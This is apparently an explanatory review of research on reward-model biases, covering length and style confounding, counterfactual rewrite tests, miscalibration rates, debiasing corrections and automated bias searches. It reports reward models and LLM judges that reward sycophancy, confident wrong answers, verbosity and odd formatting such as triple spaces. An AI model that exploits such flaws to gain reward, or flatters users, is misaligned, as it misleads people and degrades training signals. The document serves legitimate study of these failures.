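A reward model can rank whole systems well even if it often picks the wrong answer in a pair. Frick and colleagues measured both abilities on their 2024 set of arena votes, which covers 20 systems. They scored each reward model's ranking by its Spearman rank correlation with the voters' ranking, multiplied by 100.

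| Judge | Pairwise accuracy | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 93.2 |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | 56.6% | 95.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B-Reward | 57.2% | 54.1 |
| Rule that the longer answer wins | 59.8% | 33.5 |

Skywork agreed with fewer votes than a rule that picks the longer answer, but it ranked the systems slightly better than Athene did. To see how this can happen, suppose system A wins 60 of 100 votes against system B.

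| Imaginary judge | Pairwise accuracy | Share of pairs in which the judge picks A | Order of the systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks A every time | 60% | 100% | Right |
| Makes random errors on 40% of pairs | 60% | 52% | Right |
| Makes 25 errors, all in favour of B | 75% | 35% | Wrong |

The judge with the fewest errors ranks the systems in the wrong order because all its errors favour the same system. Errors that don't consistently favour one system tend to cancel out over many votes. Votes also depend on the prompt and the voter's taste, so a judge that always picked the better system would still disagree with many of them. The length rule ranks systems poorly because some systems write long answers whether or not people like them.

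Skywork's lead over Athene in rank correlation is tiny. With 20 systems, the Spearman formula is 1 − Σd²/1330, where d is the difference between a system's two ranks. The sum is 60 for Skywork and 90 for Athene. Moving one system by five places in an otherwise perfect ranking would produce a sum of 30, which equals the difference between them. The 10-point gap in accuracy is based on thousands of votes and is much firmer evidence. Experiments that train policies are needed to show which figure better predicts the results of training.

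The table describes reward models from 2024. Accuracy on these votes has risen a great deal since, with the best experimental model from Liu and colleagues reaching 79.8%. Wang and colleagues were still using the benchmark in September 2026, but both papers' main results give only accuracy on these votes, so they don't show whether newer reward models overrate particular systems. On the separate votes in *DualEval*, a proprietary reward model picked the response humans preferred in 88% of maths pairs and 74% of coding pairs, well ahead of the public model tested alongside it.

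Agreement on individual choices and agreement on model rankings still differ in recent work on other media. *HandWorldBench* (2026) compares automatic scores with human choices for eleven models that generate video of hands. The scores matched 81.7% of human choices between two videos, while the rank correlation between the scores' ranking of the eleven models and the human ranking was 0.964. Agreement on pairs was 73.7% when the score gap was at or below the median and 88.9% when it was larger.

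### When longer answers are also better

The rule about length agreed with 59.8% of arena votes, so people chose the longer answer more often than not. A reward model that scores longer answers higher may accurately reflect these choices. Frick and colleagues' data can help check this, because they report accuracy separately for votes that the shorter answer won.

| Reward model | Accuracy on all votes | Accuracy when the shorter answer won |
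|---|---|---|
| Athene-RM-70B | 66.6% | 55.8% |
| Starling-RM-34B | 62.9% | 39.2% |
| Nemotron-4-340B | 59.3% | 62.7% |

An unbiased judge could produce the same pattern that makes Starling look clearly biased towards length. Suppose the longer answer is better in 700 of 1,000 pairs and voters recognise the better answer 70% of the time. The shorter answer then wins 420 votes: 210 because it is better, and 210 because voters made a mistake. A judge that always identifies the better answer, regardless of length, would agree with half of these votes and with 84% of the votes that the longer answer won.

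If the longer answer were better in 75% of pairs and voters were right 65% of the time, the longer answer would win 58% of votes, close to the real figure. A perfect judge would then agree with 38% of the votes won by the shorter answer, about the same as Starling. Starling may well be biased towards length, but these votes cannot prove it. Nemotron's result may be more suspicious, since an unbiased judge should agree less often with votes for the shorter answer if longer answers are usually better.

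The relationship between length and score also varies by subject. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) reports that baseline reward models gave markedly lower scores to longer answers in mathematics. Pooling mathematics with ordinary conversation could hide strong links between length and score in both subjects if they ran in opposite directions.

Arena voters may also like length or formatting for its own sake. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites evidence that controlling for length substantially reorders the arena's ranking of systems. The arena's operators publish style-controlled ratings, which estimate how the systems would compare if their answers had similar length and formatting. A reward model that gives extra points for headings could match the ordinary ratings but look distorted beside the style-controlled ones. Whether its scores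 are wrong depends on whether headings help readers or only impress them, and the votes don't record why voters chose an answer.

### What adjustment can repair

Adding length to a regression, or comparing only answers of similar length, can remove confounding if the researcher has identified the confounders and measured them accurately. Quality is the hardest to measure. *SEAL* does not include length among its 19 features, and it records helpfulness only as yes or no. If eloquent answers tend to be longer or more helpful than others with the same helpfulness label, the imprint of eloquence will partly reflect those qualities.

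A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose people's preference is Y = 2C, where C is quality, and they don't care about length L. Put C and L on scales with a variance of 1 and let ρ be the correlation between them. The researcher sees only a noisy measure of quality, with error variance s². A regression of Y on measured quality and length then gives length a weight of

2ρs² / (1 + s² − ρ²).

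If ρ and s² are both 0.5, length gets a weight of 0.4 even though nobody values it, and the weight of quality falls from 2 to 1.2. Length would get no weight if the researcher could measure quality exactly. Collecting more votes doesn't help, because the error comes from measuring quality imprecisely.

*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) simulates the same problem with length set to have no effect, and finds a false weight of about 0.53 for length. An adjustment brings that weight close to zero, as it should be. With real votes, nobody knows the true weight in advance, and an adjustment that removes everything linked to length may also remove something people value.

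*Reward Bias Substitution* describes two methods that weakened the link between score and length. One balanced the lengths in the training data, and the other separated length from quality inside the reward model. Both also lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators had wanted the longer answer. *One Bias After Another* proposes a better target, which is that length should make no difference between equally correct answers, even if scores are still related to length in general.

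Adjusting for one feature can also leave the effects of others in place. AlpacaEval uses a language model as its judge and corrects the results for length. Zhu and colleagues report that the SimPO system still had a win rate of 72.4% after this correction, compared with 57.5% for GPT-4o, which had a much higher arena rating. Length therefore doesn't fully explain why the judge overrated the SimPO system.

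Some confounders are missing from the data. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) points out that the person who judges two answers often wrote the prompt too. People who ask about code may want brief answers while people who ask for travel advice want detailed ones, so a reward model may treat a difference between users as an effect of the type of prompt. In the paper's case study, randomising the type of prompt removed this confounding, but users of a real service choose their own prompts. Researchers can more easily randomise the answers, by making two versions of one answer that differ in a single attribute.

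## Controlled experiments: changing one attribute of an answer

A researcher can test whether a reward model rewards length by making an answer longer and seeing how the score changes. The two versions form a counterfactual pair. Ideally, they differ only in length, whereas ordinary answers of different lengths also differ in other ways that can confound the comparison.

In these experiments, distortion means that a reward model ranks two versions of an answer differently from a reference standard. Some researchers use the majority human preference as the standard, and others use the rule that a correct answer should rank above an incorrect one.

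### Why one rewrite is not enough

Writing thousands of pairs by hand would take too long, so researchers ask a language model to rewrite existing answers. The rewrite often changes more than the instruction asks for. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, demonstrated this with film reviews and an attribute that should make no difference, whether the review starts with a vowel. They planted typos only in the reviews that did, then told the language model GPT-4o to change the opening and nothing else. GPT-4o corrected the typos too. A reward model called FsfairX gave one review these scores:

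| Version | Starts with a vowel | Has typos | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Yes | Yes | −7.6 |
| Rewrite | No | No | −5.6 |
| Rewrite of the rewrite | Yes | No | −5.6 |

Comparing the original with the first rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points, but the typos in the original caused the difference. Neither rewrite contains typos, so the two have the same score, and comparing them correctly shows that starting with a vowel has no effect.

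This can happen without planted typos. Suppose GPT-4o's polish adds 1 point to any answer, and 80% of the original answers are long. The polish lowers the estimated value of length by 1 point when GPT-4o shortens a long answer, and raises it by 1 point when GPT-4o lengthens a short one. On average, the estimate is 0.6 points too low (−0.8 + 0.2). More data wouldn't help, because the error depends on the mix of long and short originals.

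### Rewriting twice

RATE stands for Rewrite-based Attribute Treatment Estimator. It avoids the problem by comparing only rewrites with each other. A language model reverses the attribute in each answer, then rewrites the result to restore it. Write Re(y, 1) for a rewrite that gives answer y the attribute and Re(y, 0) for one that removes it. The estimate for a single answer is

- r(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − r(Re(y, 0)) if the original has the attribute
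- r(Re(y, 1)) − r(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)) if it doesn't.

The average difference in score between the versions with and without the attribute, taken over all the answers, estimates how much the attribute changes the score. Researchers can also average separately over the answers that originally had the attribute and those that didn't, since removing it may matter more or less than adding it.

The method depends on two assumptions. The first is that the side effects of rewriting follow the same distribution in both directions, so GPT-4o is as likely to fix typos when it adds the attribute as when it removes it. The second is that the score is a sum, f(attribute, fixed features) + g(side effects). The difference between the two rewrites is then

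f(1, fixed features) − f(0, fixed features) + g(second set of side effects) − g(first set).

The last two terms have the same average, so they cancel and leave the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues prove that the estimate is unbiased under these conditions.

The first assumption is doubtful for length. A language model may lengthen an answer by adding a useful example, and will probably cut that example when it shortens the answer. Suppose a reward model gives 0.5 points for the example and nothing for extra words. RATE will then estimate the effect of length as 0.5, because only the longer version has the example. Someone has to read a sample of the pairs and judge whether they differ only in the intended way.

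In the typo experiment, the RATE estimate stayed close to zero as the researchers added more typos, while the single-rewrite estimate became increasingly negative. They also tested a classifier that detects positive sentiment, whose scores should depend little on length. As they made long reviews more likely to be positive, the effect of length estimated by a plain comparison of long and short reviews grew. Both rewriting methods gave estimates near zero, but only the RATE estimate stayed steady.

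The choice of method also changes the results for real reward models. Plain comparisons gave much larger effects than RATE for length, complexity and helpfulness, and smaller ones for sentiment. The company NCSOFT built a reward model to correct several biases in FsfairX, including length bias, but the model's improvement on length was smaller under RATE than it had first appeared. Reber and colleagues suggest that reported length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison.

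Rewriting is cheap enough for large tests. Producing both rewrites for 25,000 film reviews cost about $60. Human judgements cost much more. RATE doesn't use any, so it can show what a reward model responds to but not whether people respond the same way.

### Skew and miscalibration

Bharadwaj and colleagues added human judgements to pairs made with RATE. For each pair, let Δ be the score of the version with more of an attribute minus the score of the version with less. They calculated two rates over N pairs:

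- Skew = (number of pairs with Δ > 0) / N
- Miscalibration rate = (number of pairs on which the reward model and the human majority favour different versions) / N

People also have a skew, the share of pairs in which the majority favours the version with more of the attribute. Neither rate accounts for the size of Δ, so a lead of 0.01 points counts as much as a lead of 10.

A reward model can have the same skew as people and still differ from them on every pair. Suppose the model scores the longer version higher in pairs 1 to 50 and the shorter one higher in pairs 51 to 100, while people prefer the opposite version in each pair. Both have a skew of 50%, so the model appears to favour length exactly as much as people do, but the miscalibration rate is 100%.

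If the model's skew is a and the human skew is b, the miscalibration rate is between |a − b| and the smaller of a + b and 2 − a − b. When both skews are 50%, the rate can be anywhere from 0 to 100%, but when both are 90%, it can't exceed 20%, even if the model does no better than chance at identifying which pairs are the exceptions.

### Five attributes

*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness, with 100 pairs for each. The researchers took the prompts for the first three from Chatbot Arena. For sycophancy, they generated questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" For vagueness, they used questions about language-processing research.

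Three people judged each pair and could call it a tie. Paid participants from the online platform Prolific judged four of the attributes. The authors judged vagueness themselves because the questions required expertise, but they knew the study's aim.

The study tested four reward models with 2 billion to 27 billion parameters. All four were trained on the same Skywork preference data, so the results are better evidence about the effects of that dataset than about reward models in general. The table gives the averages across the four models.

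| Attribute | Reward models' skew | Human skew | Miscalibration rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | About the same | 12.6% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | Below 44% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | Above 50% |
| Vagueness | About 61% | Much lower | Above 50% |
| Sycophancy | Slightly below the human skew | About 50% | 40.6% |

The upper limit for length follows from the other four rates and the overall average of 39.4%.

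Jargon provides the clearest evidence of a distortion. A rule that always picks the plainer version would disagree with the human majority on 20.9% of pairs, but the reward models disagreed with the majority on more than half. If they had favoured jargon in a random 47.5% of pairs, the expected disagreement would have been 0.475 × 0.791 + 0.525 × 0.209, or about 49%. Their scores evidently did not help predict when people would prefer jargon.

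Structure has the lowest miscalibration rate, mainly because the reward models and the judges both nearly always chose the more structured answer. The low rate doesn't show much skill either, since always picking the structured version would have given a rate of about 10.5%, slightly better than the reward models' rate.

That agreement may also come from a shared bias, which a miscalibration rate can't reveal. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) reports that human evaluators are among the judges with strong biases towards lists, links, bold text and emojis.

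The result for vagueness may partly reflect structure. In the example Bharadwaj and colleagues print, the vague answer is a series of labelled points and the specific one is prose. If many pairs looked like this, the models' strong preference for structure could have raised their skew towards vagueness.

The researchers also tested three general-purpose language models as judges: GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The models chose the more sycophantic answer roughly 75% to 85% of the time, far more often than people did. GPT-4o was judging answers it had generated.

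To look for a cause, the researchers examined 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one answer in a pair was structured, it was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time, compared with 54.4% when only one answer used jargon. On the test pairs, the average correlation between having more of an attribute and being chosen was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for the models. This fits the idea that the models exaggerate weak patterns in their training data. But a 54.4% preference for jargon is very weak, and the study had no reward models trained on other data for comparison.

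### How much disagreement is noise

A small panel of judges can reach a different verdict from the wider population. Suppose each judge sides with the population majority 70% of the time, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three do so is

0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.343 + 0.441 = 0.784.

A perfect reward model, which always matched the population majority, would therefore have a miscalibration rate of about 22%. This noise floor depends strongly on how reliable the judges are.

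| Chance that one judge sides with the population majority | Chance that a majority of three does | Miscalibration rate of a perfect model |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 64.8% | 35.2% |
| 70% | 78.4% | 21.6% |
| 80% | 89.6% | 10.4% |
| 90% | 97.2% | 2.8% |

Noise also makes some real disagreements look like agreement, so subtracting the floor from the observed rate would be wrong. If the floor is f and the reward model really disagrees with the population majority on a share t of pairs, the expected rate is f + t · (1 − 2f). With a floor of 21.6% and an observed average of 39.4%, t is 31%. Noise pulls every rate towards 50%, so it cannot explain a rate above 50%.

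Sampling error adds to this. For 100 pairs and a rate of 39.4%, the standard error is √(0.394 × 0.606 / 100), or 4.9 percentage points, so the 95% margin is about 10 points either way. A perfect model with an expected rate of 21.6% could easily score from 14% to 30%. Testing four reward models doesn't reduce the error much, because all four tests use the same pairs and human votes.

Seventy per cent may be too high an assumption for some of these attributes. Bharadwaj and colleagues report an agreement rate that counts a unanimous vote as 1 and a two-to-one vote as two-thirds. Three people voting by coin toss would be unanimous a quarter of the time and score 75% on average. The judges scored 85.7% on vagueness, 80.7% on structure and 77.3% on jargon, but only 74.1% on sycophancy and 71.9% on length.

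In about two-thirds of the pairs with a clear winner, most judges favoured the shorter version, which suggests they weren't just guessing about length. Tie votes may have counted as dissent and lowered the agreement rate. Still, the human reference for length and sycophancy is weak, and the findings on jargon and vagueness deserve more confidence.

The calculation also counts minority votes as mistakes, but Zhang and colleagues' study of diverging preferences traced most disagreements to unclear prompts or differences in taste. Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which covers more than 100,000 human comparisons of AI models, found that predictions of people's preferences were at most 66% accurate.

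### Retraining against the bias

Bharadwaj and colleagues then tried to correct the reward models. They took training pairs in which neither answer had a given attribute and had GPT-4o add it to the rejected answer, leaving the preferred answer unchanged. They retrained the models on 500 to 1,000 of these edited pairs per attribute, in some cases with extra examples from Chatbot Arena.

The average miscalibration rate fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and the average gap between the models' skew and the human skew fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed. The results for individual attributes were uneven.

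| Attribute | Change in skew, in points | Change in miscalibration rate, in points | 95% interval for the change in miscalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | −29.8 | −22.7 | −36.0 to −9.4 |
| Jargon | −25.8 | −17.0 | −31.1 to −2.9 |
| Length | −15.2 | −3.4 | −17.8 to +11.0 |
| Sycophancy | −7.9 | +3.8 | −11.0 to +18.7 |
| Structure | −10.0 | +4.7 | −5.4 to +14.9 |

Only the improvements for jargon and vagueness are clearly larger than sampling error. For length, the skew fell by 15 points while the miscalibration rate barely changed. The retrained models favoured the longer version less often, but they were hardly better at identifying the pairs in which people favoured it.

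Training on the new pairs always pushes a model to disfavour the attribute, whether or not people like it. This is reasonable for jargon, which people mostly disliked, but makes less sense for structure, where the models' skew already matched the human one, or for sycophancy, where the models' skew was already lower than the human one.

GPT-4o wrote both the training pairs and the test pairs, using much the same instructions. A reward model might therefore score well on the test by learning to recognise how GPT-4o adds jargon, without getting better at judging jargon from other writers. Testing on pairs written by people or by a different language model would show whether the improvement carries over.

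### Correct answers as the standard

*One Bias After Another* uses questions with known answers to avoid relying on noisy human votes. It tests five reward models: three from the newer Skywork-Reward-V2 family, one from the research institute AllenAI, and a 2023 model based on DeBERTa, an older network.

The length experiment uses school maths problems. A language model attempted each problem many times, and the researchers kept one correct solution, averaging 171 words, and one incorrect solution, averaging 184. The model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. The table shows how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

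| Reward model | Concise correct solution | Verbose correct solution | Verbose solution after a correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 46.6% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 75.9% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 81.4% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 75.5% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 69.8% |

DeBERTa did no better than chance when the solutions had similar lengths, so its 83.7% mostly reflects a preference for longer text. The four newer models did worse when the correct solution was longer. The researchers link this to training data that developers curated to remove a preference for length, which may have made the models favor shorter text instead.

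Part of the drop could come from the rewriting itself, because the verbose solution was rewritten once while the incorrect solution is an original. If the rewriting also made the explanation clumsier or introduced a small mistake, that may have lowered the reward model scores. Rewriting the verbose solution back to a concise one, as in RATE, would help separate the effect of verbosity from the effect of rewriting.

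In the hedging experiment, the researchers compared answers that began "The answer is" with answers that began "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is". They used four sets of questions on mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. Hedging the correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6 percentage points on average. The drop ranged from 9.4 points for DeBERTa, which wasn't very accurate to begin with, to 30.6 for the smallest Skywork model.

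The models also gave blunt wrong answers higher scores than hedged wrong ones. Skywork-Llama-8B scored the hedged version higher on only 0.7% of maths questions. Training on such scores would give a policy little incentive to express doubt, even when its answer was wrong.

Using correctness as the standard avoids the noise of three human votes, and the largest set has more than 13,000 test questions, so sampling error is small. But the results don't show that the reward models depart from human preference. As in the example of Rome and New York, people may prefer a confident wrong answer, and a reward model that predicts their choice will look distorted only when compared with the answer key.

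Correctness doesn't settle every comparison in the study either. The researchers hold that a hedged wrong answer should score at least as high as a blunt wrong answer. That is sensible for an AI system that people rely on, but both answers are equally wrong according to an answer key.

### Edits to step-by-step reasoning

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole answer, which gives a policy more places to gain undeserved points. *EST-PRM* (Shihab, Afrin and colleagues, 2026) tested five of these models with edits that shouldn't change whether a maths solution is correct. The edits added redundant steps, reordered steps that didn't depend on each other, and inserted words such as "clearly".

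Redundant steps can raise a score by simple arithmetic if the model averages over steps. Suppose a solution has k steps with an average score of r, and someone adds m restatements with an average score of s. The overall score changes by

m / (k + m) · (s − r).

Adding two restatements that each score 0.9 would raise a four-step solution's average score from 0.6 to 0.7. Restating something true is easy, so these steps may well score higher than the difficult ones.

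The changes that most affected scores varied by model. Adding redundant steps raised the score by more than 10% in 47.6% of solutions for Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, but in only 11.8% for a Skywork model, which was more sensitive to reordering. Reordering lowered the correlation between score and correctness from 0.38 to 0.23 for Math-Shepherd. Confident wording had little effect on this correlation for any model.

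The reordering results need some caution, because reordering can break a solution's argument, and a lower score is then reasonable. Human annotators checked 500 of the edited solutions and judged the reasoning invalid in 11.3% of the reordered ones. Shihab and colleagues excluded the invalid solutions they found, but annotators did not check most of the 4,687 solutions in the final test.

### Removing a known bias

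Developers can also correct a reward model without retraining it. In *One Bias After Another*, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations for verbose answers and for concise ones. The difference between the two averages gives a direction, p, that represents verbosity. They scaled p to length 1 and removed that part of each answer's activations h:

h_new = h − (p·h) · p.

For a reward model whose score is w·h + b, this is the same as removing the part of the weights w that points along p. Moving an answer's activations along p then no longer changes its score.

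For three of the four newer models, the correction brought accuracy on verbose solutions much closer to accuracy on concise ones. The fourth, Skywork-Llama-8B, improved by only 2 points. DeBERTa stopped rewarding verbosity, and its accuracy fell to about chance. A similar correction for hedging cut the average loss of accuracy from 22.6 points to almost nothing. Average accuracy on the general benchmark RewardBench 2 stayed within one point of its original 70.1%.

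The position of the correct answer in a list of options also affected the scores. The researchers' correction helped some models, particularly DeBERTa, but did little for others.

The correction failed on sycophancy. The researchers had a user suggest an answer and checked whether the reward model then favoured it. On one set of questions, the correction reduced how often Skywork-Qwen-8B switched from a right answer to the user's wrong one, from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also reduced how often the model switched from a wrong answer to the user's right one, from 57.0% to 16.8%. The direction that the researchers removed seems to represent agreement in general, including useful agreement with a user who is right.

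Length corrections can involve a similar trade-off. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) compared three methods on RM-Bench, where the better answer has the more elaborate style in easy pairs and the plainer style in hard pairs. The table gives the accuracy of FsfairX.

| Correction | Easy pairs | Hard pairs | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
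| None | 88.4% | 49.8% | 71.3% |
| Fixed penalty for each character | 82.4% | 59.6% | 73.0% |
| Estimated effect of length subtracted | 59.6% | 80.1% | 71.3% |
| Activity of selected neurons fixed at its median | 89.0% | 49.0% | 71.2% |

Subtracting the estimated effect of length raised accuracy by 30 points on the hard pairs and lowered it by 29 on the easy ones. A developer who looked only at the hard pairs would have missed the loss. Shinoda and colleagues' proposed method (last row) avoids this trade-off by changing very little. It did slightly better on a second reward model, where accuracy on the hard pairs rose from 45.7% to 47.6%.

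The best correction also depends on the reward model and the data. Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *BiasReducer*, prepare a set of edits to the weights w, each for one attribute such as length, confidence or sycophancy. For a new dataset, they choose the edits for the attributes that most affect the scores. They can do this without knowing which answers people preferred, and using 100 answers per subset usually led to the same choice as using the full data.

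Across five reward models, combining several edits raised average accuracy by 8.3 percentage points on the hard pairs of RM-Bench, 18.0 points on a set of arena votes in which style conflicts with preference, and 6.9 points on a third benchmark. Applying the same sycophancy edit everywhere raised accuracy on the arena votes by only 5.0 points. During training, one policy's answers grew from 274 to 331 words with the original reward model but only to 285 with the edited one, and an independent language model rated the quality of the shorter answers slightly higher.

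In the largest of these gains, average accuracy on the arena votes rose from 32.8% to 50.8%. The reward models had been choosing the wrong answer most of the time, and after the correction they did only about as well as chance, because removing a misleading preference for style doesn't enable a model to recognise the better answer.

Choosing edits without human preferences can also select attributes that people value, because the method picks attributes for their strong influence on the scores. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, structure had a very strong influence on the reward models, and people liked it just as much. Liu and colleagues reduce this risk by limiting how much accuracy an edit may lose on ordinary preference pairs, but their method can correct only the attributes they listed in advance.

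## Open-ended searches for distortions nobody listed

An automated search found that a leading reward model often gives higher scores to responses with triple spaces between words, which few researchers would think to test. Searches of this kind don't start from a list of attributes. Some score every possible short answer, while others use a language model to generate guesses about what a reward model might be rewarding, then test them.

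A search produces candidates, and someone has to decide which are distortions. In these studies, a distortion can be a departure from the rankings of website volunteers, a difference between reward models trained on the same data, or a preference that differs from a language model judge's.

### Scoring every one-word answer

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, punctuation marks or fragments of computer code. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten openly available reward models to score every token in each model's vocabulary as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The reward models were built from two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. Llama 3 has about 128,000 tokens and Gemma about 256,000.

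Two reward models from the same developer gave very different rankings. The Gemma-based one put "LOVE" at the top and words for violent crimes at the bottom. The Llama-based one put "freedom" at the top and mostly code fragments at the bottom, but "homosexuals" also appeared there, below "jihadists". Christian and colleagues suspect that words for minority groups appear in the training data mostly in answers that annotators rejected as unsafe.

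In all ten models, most tokens got low scores and a few scored far above the rest. In eight of the ten, the scores also distinguished more sharply between positive words than between negative ones, as measured by the slope of scores against published ratings of each word's emotional tone.

When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, the slope was on average steeper for negative words, although only five models showed this pattern. Christian and colleagues compare it to the way people focus on a holiday's attractions when booking and its drawbacks when cancelling. A simpler explanation is that negative words are suitable answers to this prompt, so it makes sense for a reward model to distinguish between them. However, the rankings for the two prompts were not mirror images, since many tokens scored badly on both, while "depends" and "impossible" scored well on both.

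Common words also tended to get higher scores. After the researchers accounted for emotional tone, this effect was statistically significant in two models for the "best thing" prompt, five for "greatest" and eight for "worst". The researchers call the effect overvaluation, but a familiar word may be a better answer than an obscure one.

### Checking the rankings against people

Christian and colleagues used EloEverything as their human reference. Visitors to this website see two items, which can be things, people or concepts, and choose which to rank higher. It had 12,515 users, about 7,500 items and 1.8 million choices. The reward models scored each of these items as an answer to a similar question.

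Reward models' rankings agreed modestly with the human one, with an average Kendall correlation of 0.29. Kendall correlation is the share of item pairs that two rankings put in the same order, minus the share they put in opposite orders. Ignoring ties, 0.29 means that the model and human rankings agreed on about 64% of pairs. Two reward models agreed with each other on about 78%.

| Item | Human rank | Average rank among reward models |
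|---|---|---|
| Universe | 1 | 320 |
| Technology | 48 | 634 |
| Human sexual activity | 45 | 5,913 |
| Black people | 203 | 6,591 |

Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first. ArmoRM's favourite was the book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and another model's was "Sports bra".

The website's volunteers don't represent the general population, and the question "Which do you rank higher?" doesn't specify a standard, so someone might put the universe first because everything else depends on it. The low rank of "Black people" is more worrying, but it could reflect either a bias against that group or a general caution about naming any ethnic group. Comparing the scores of several ethnic groups would help separate these explanations.

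Scoring every token removes sampling error, but it does not prevent false discoveries. A reader can find something striking at either end of any ranking of 128,000 tokens. The ranking is also complete for only one prompt and one answer length. Gemma's vocabulary allows about 65 billion two-token answers, far too many to score.

For longer answers, the researchers used an algorithm that repeatedly swaps tokens to raise the score. On the small Gemma-based model, short strings that combined "LIFE" or "LOVE" with asterisks (a common code for bold type) scored above 9, while the best single token scored 4.6. The one-token results were therefore a poor guide to how high an answer a token or two longer could score. Many of the best strings were also ungrammatical, such as "Keep it imperfections beautiful Cheers friend !" A policy would rarely write anything like this, because it starts out as a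 fluent language model.

### Values inherited from the base model

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" came from two models that happened to have different base models, the language models they had started from. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, tested whether the base model was responsible. They used a psychological dictionary that classes words as agency (individual goals, such as "success") or communion (relationships, such as "friends"), rather than picking out striking words. They also increased the prompts to 54, half asking about good things and half about bad ones.

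On the positive prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based models did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed on the negative prompts. On average, the ten highest-scoring tokens included five communion words and no agency words for Gemma-based models, compared with 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words for Llama-based models. Because the analysis used fixed word lists and corrected for multiple tests, this is much firmer evidence than a few words from the top of a ranking. But the comparison covered only four Gemma-based and six Llama-based models, and some of them came from the same developer.

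The researchers then looked at the base models themselves. Llama gave agency words relatively high probabilities as answers and Gemma favoured communion words, even before either had any training on human preferences. To find the largest differences between the two without a word list, they gave each token the score

½ · (p + q) · (log q − log p),

where p is its probability under Gemma and q its probability under Llama. A rise from 10% to 50% scores 0.48. A rise from one in a trillion to one in a billion is proportionally much larger, but scores almost nothing because neither model would ever give that answer. "Freedom" had the highest score of 85,517 tokens, and "Love" had the second lowest, just above a formatting mark. "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of Llama and Gemma models of different sizes.

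Finally, the researchers trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical settings and the same 77,000 preference pairs. The gap in how the two ranked agency and communion words narrowed early, then stabilised about a third of the way through training without closing. With a different dataset, removing most of the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs. Reward models based on Alibaba's Qwen family still differed from the others after that much training.

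This study doesn't compare the scores with human judgments, so it can't show which base model gives scores closer to people's values. But if two reward models learn from the same people's choices and rank the same answers differently, at least one must depart from what those people prefer. The preference data probably contain few one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, so the scores for such answers would depend more on the base model's tendencies. The effect may be smaller for longer answers to ordinary requests.

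### Proposing and refining suspicions

Other searches use whole answers, and some of these look for individual mistakes. Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a reward model to find its own failures without a preset list of attributes. A developer can retrain on these failures but still has to work out what they have in common.

Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026), in *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, look for general descriptions instead. They count an attribute as a bias if adding it raises the average score while a judge prefers the version with the attribute less than half the time. The judge is a language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, standing in for people. The search has five steps:

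1. A language model writes user prompts on 20 topics. Six other language models answer them, and the reward model scores the answers.
2. A language model compares answers to the same prompt and suggests attributes that are more common in the high-scoring ones. Its instructions don't mention reward model biases, so that it won't just repeat well-known examples.
3. Another language model adds each attribute to existing answers, and the reward model and the judge compare the resulting counterfactual pairs.
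4. The attributes that best combine a high reward with the judge's disapproval survive. A language model proposes variations on them, and the testing starts again.
5. After five rounds, the survivors face new prompts and rewriters from three companies. The researchers then remove duplicates and anything they think people wouldn't mind.

The search targeted Skywork-V2-8B, which then led the RewardBench 2 leaderboard, and produced 17 candidates from seven of the topics. In a final test on unseen prompts, ten were statistically significant for both the reward model and the judge. To pass, an effect had to appear with at least two of the three rewriters, after a correction for the number of candidates. The other seven failed even though they had already passed one round of validation, which shows why a search through hundreds of attributes needs fresh data at the end, although the final test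 also had a stricter threshold.

These checks control for chance but not for the judge's preferences. One confirmed "bias" was suggesting that distressed users see a mental health professional when they ask for support for a conspiracy theory. Another was adding steps for reporting unethical behaviour to the police. Some users would find these additions patronising, but others might welcome them. The judge may also be biased. *BiasScope* (2026) runs a similar automated search for biases in language models that act as judges, using the models' explanations of their mistakes to suggest further biases.

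### Triple spaces and invented quotations

A series of variations on prompts about politics revealed the preference for extra spaces. The table shows how much each version raised the average score and how often the judge preferred the answer with it.

| Round | Attribute | Change in score | Judge's preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Spelling or typing errors | −0.40 | 6% |
| 1 | Repeated words | −0.76 | 0% |
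| 2 | Extra spacing between words | +0.91 | 22% |
| 3 | Triple spaces between words | +0.41 | 3% |

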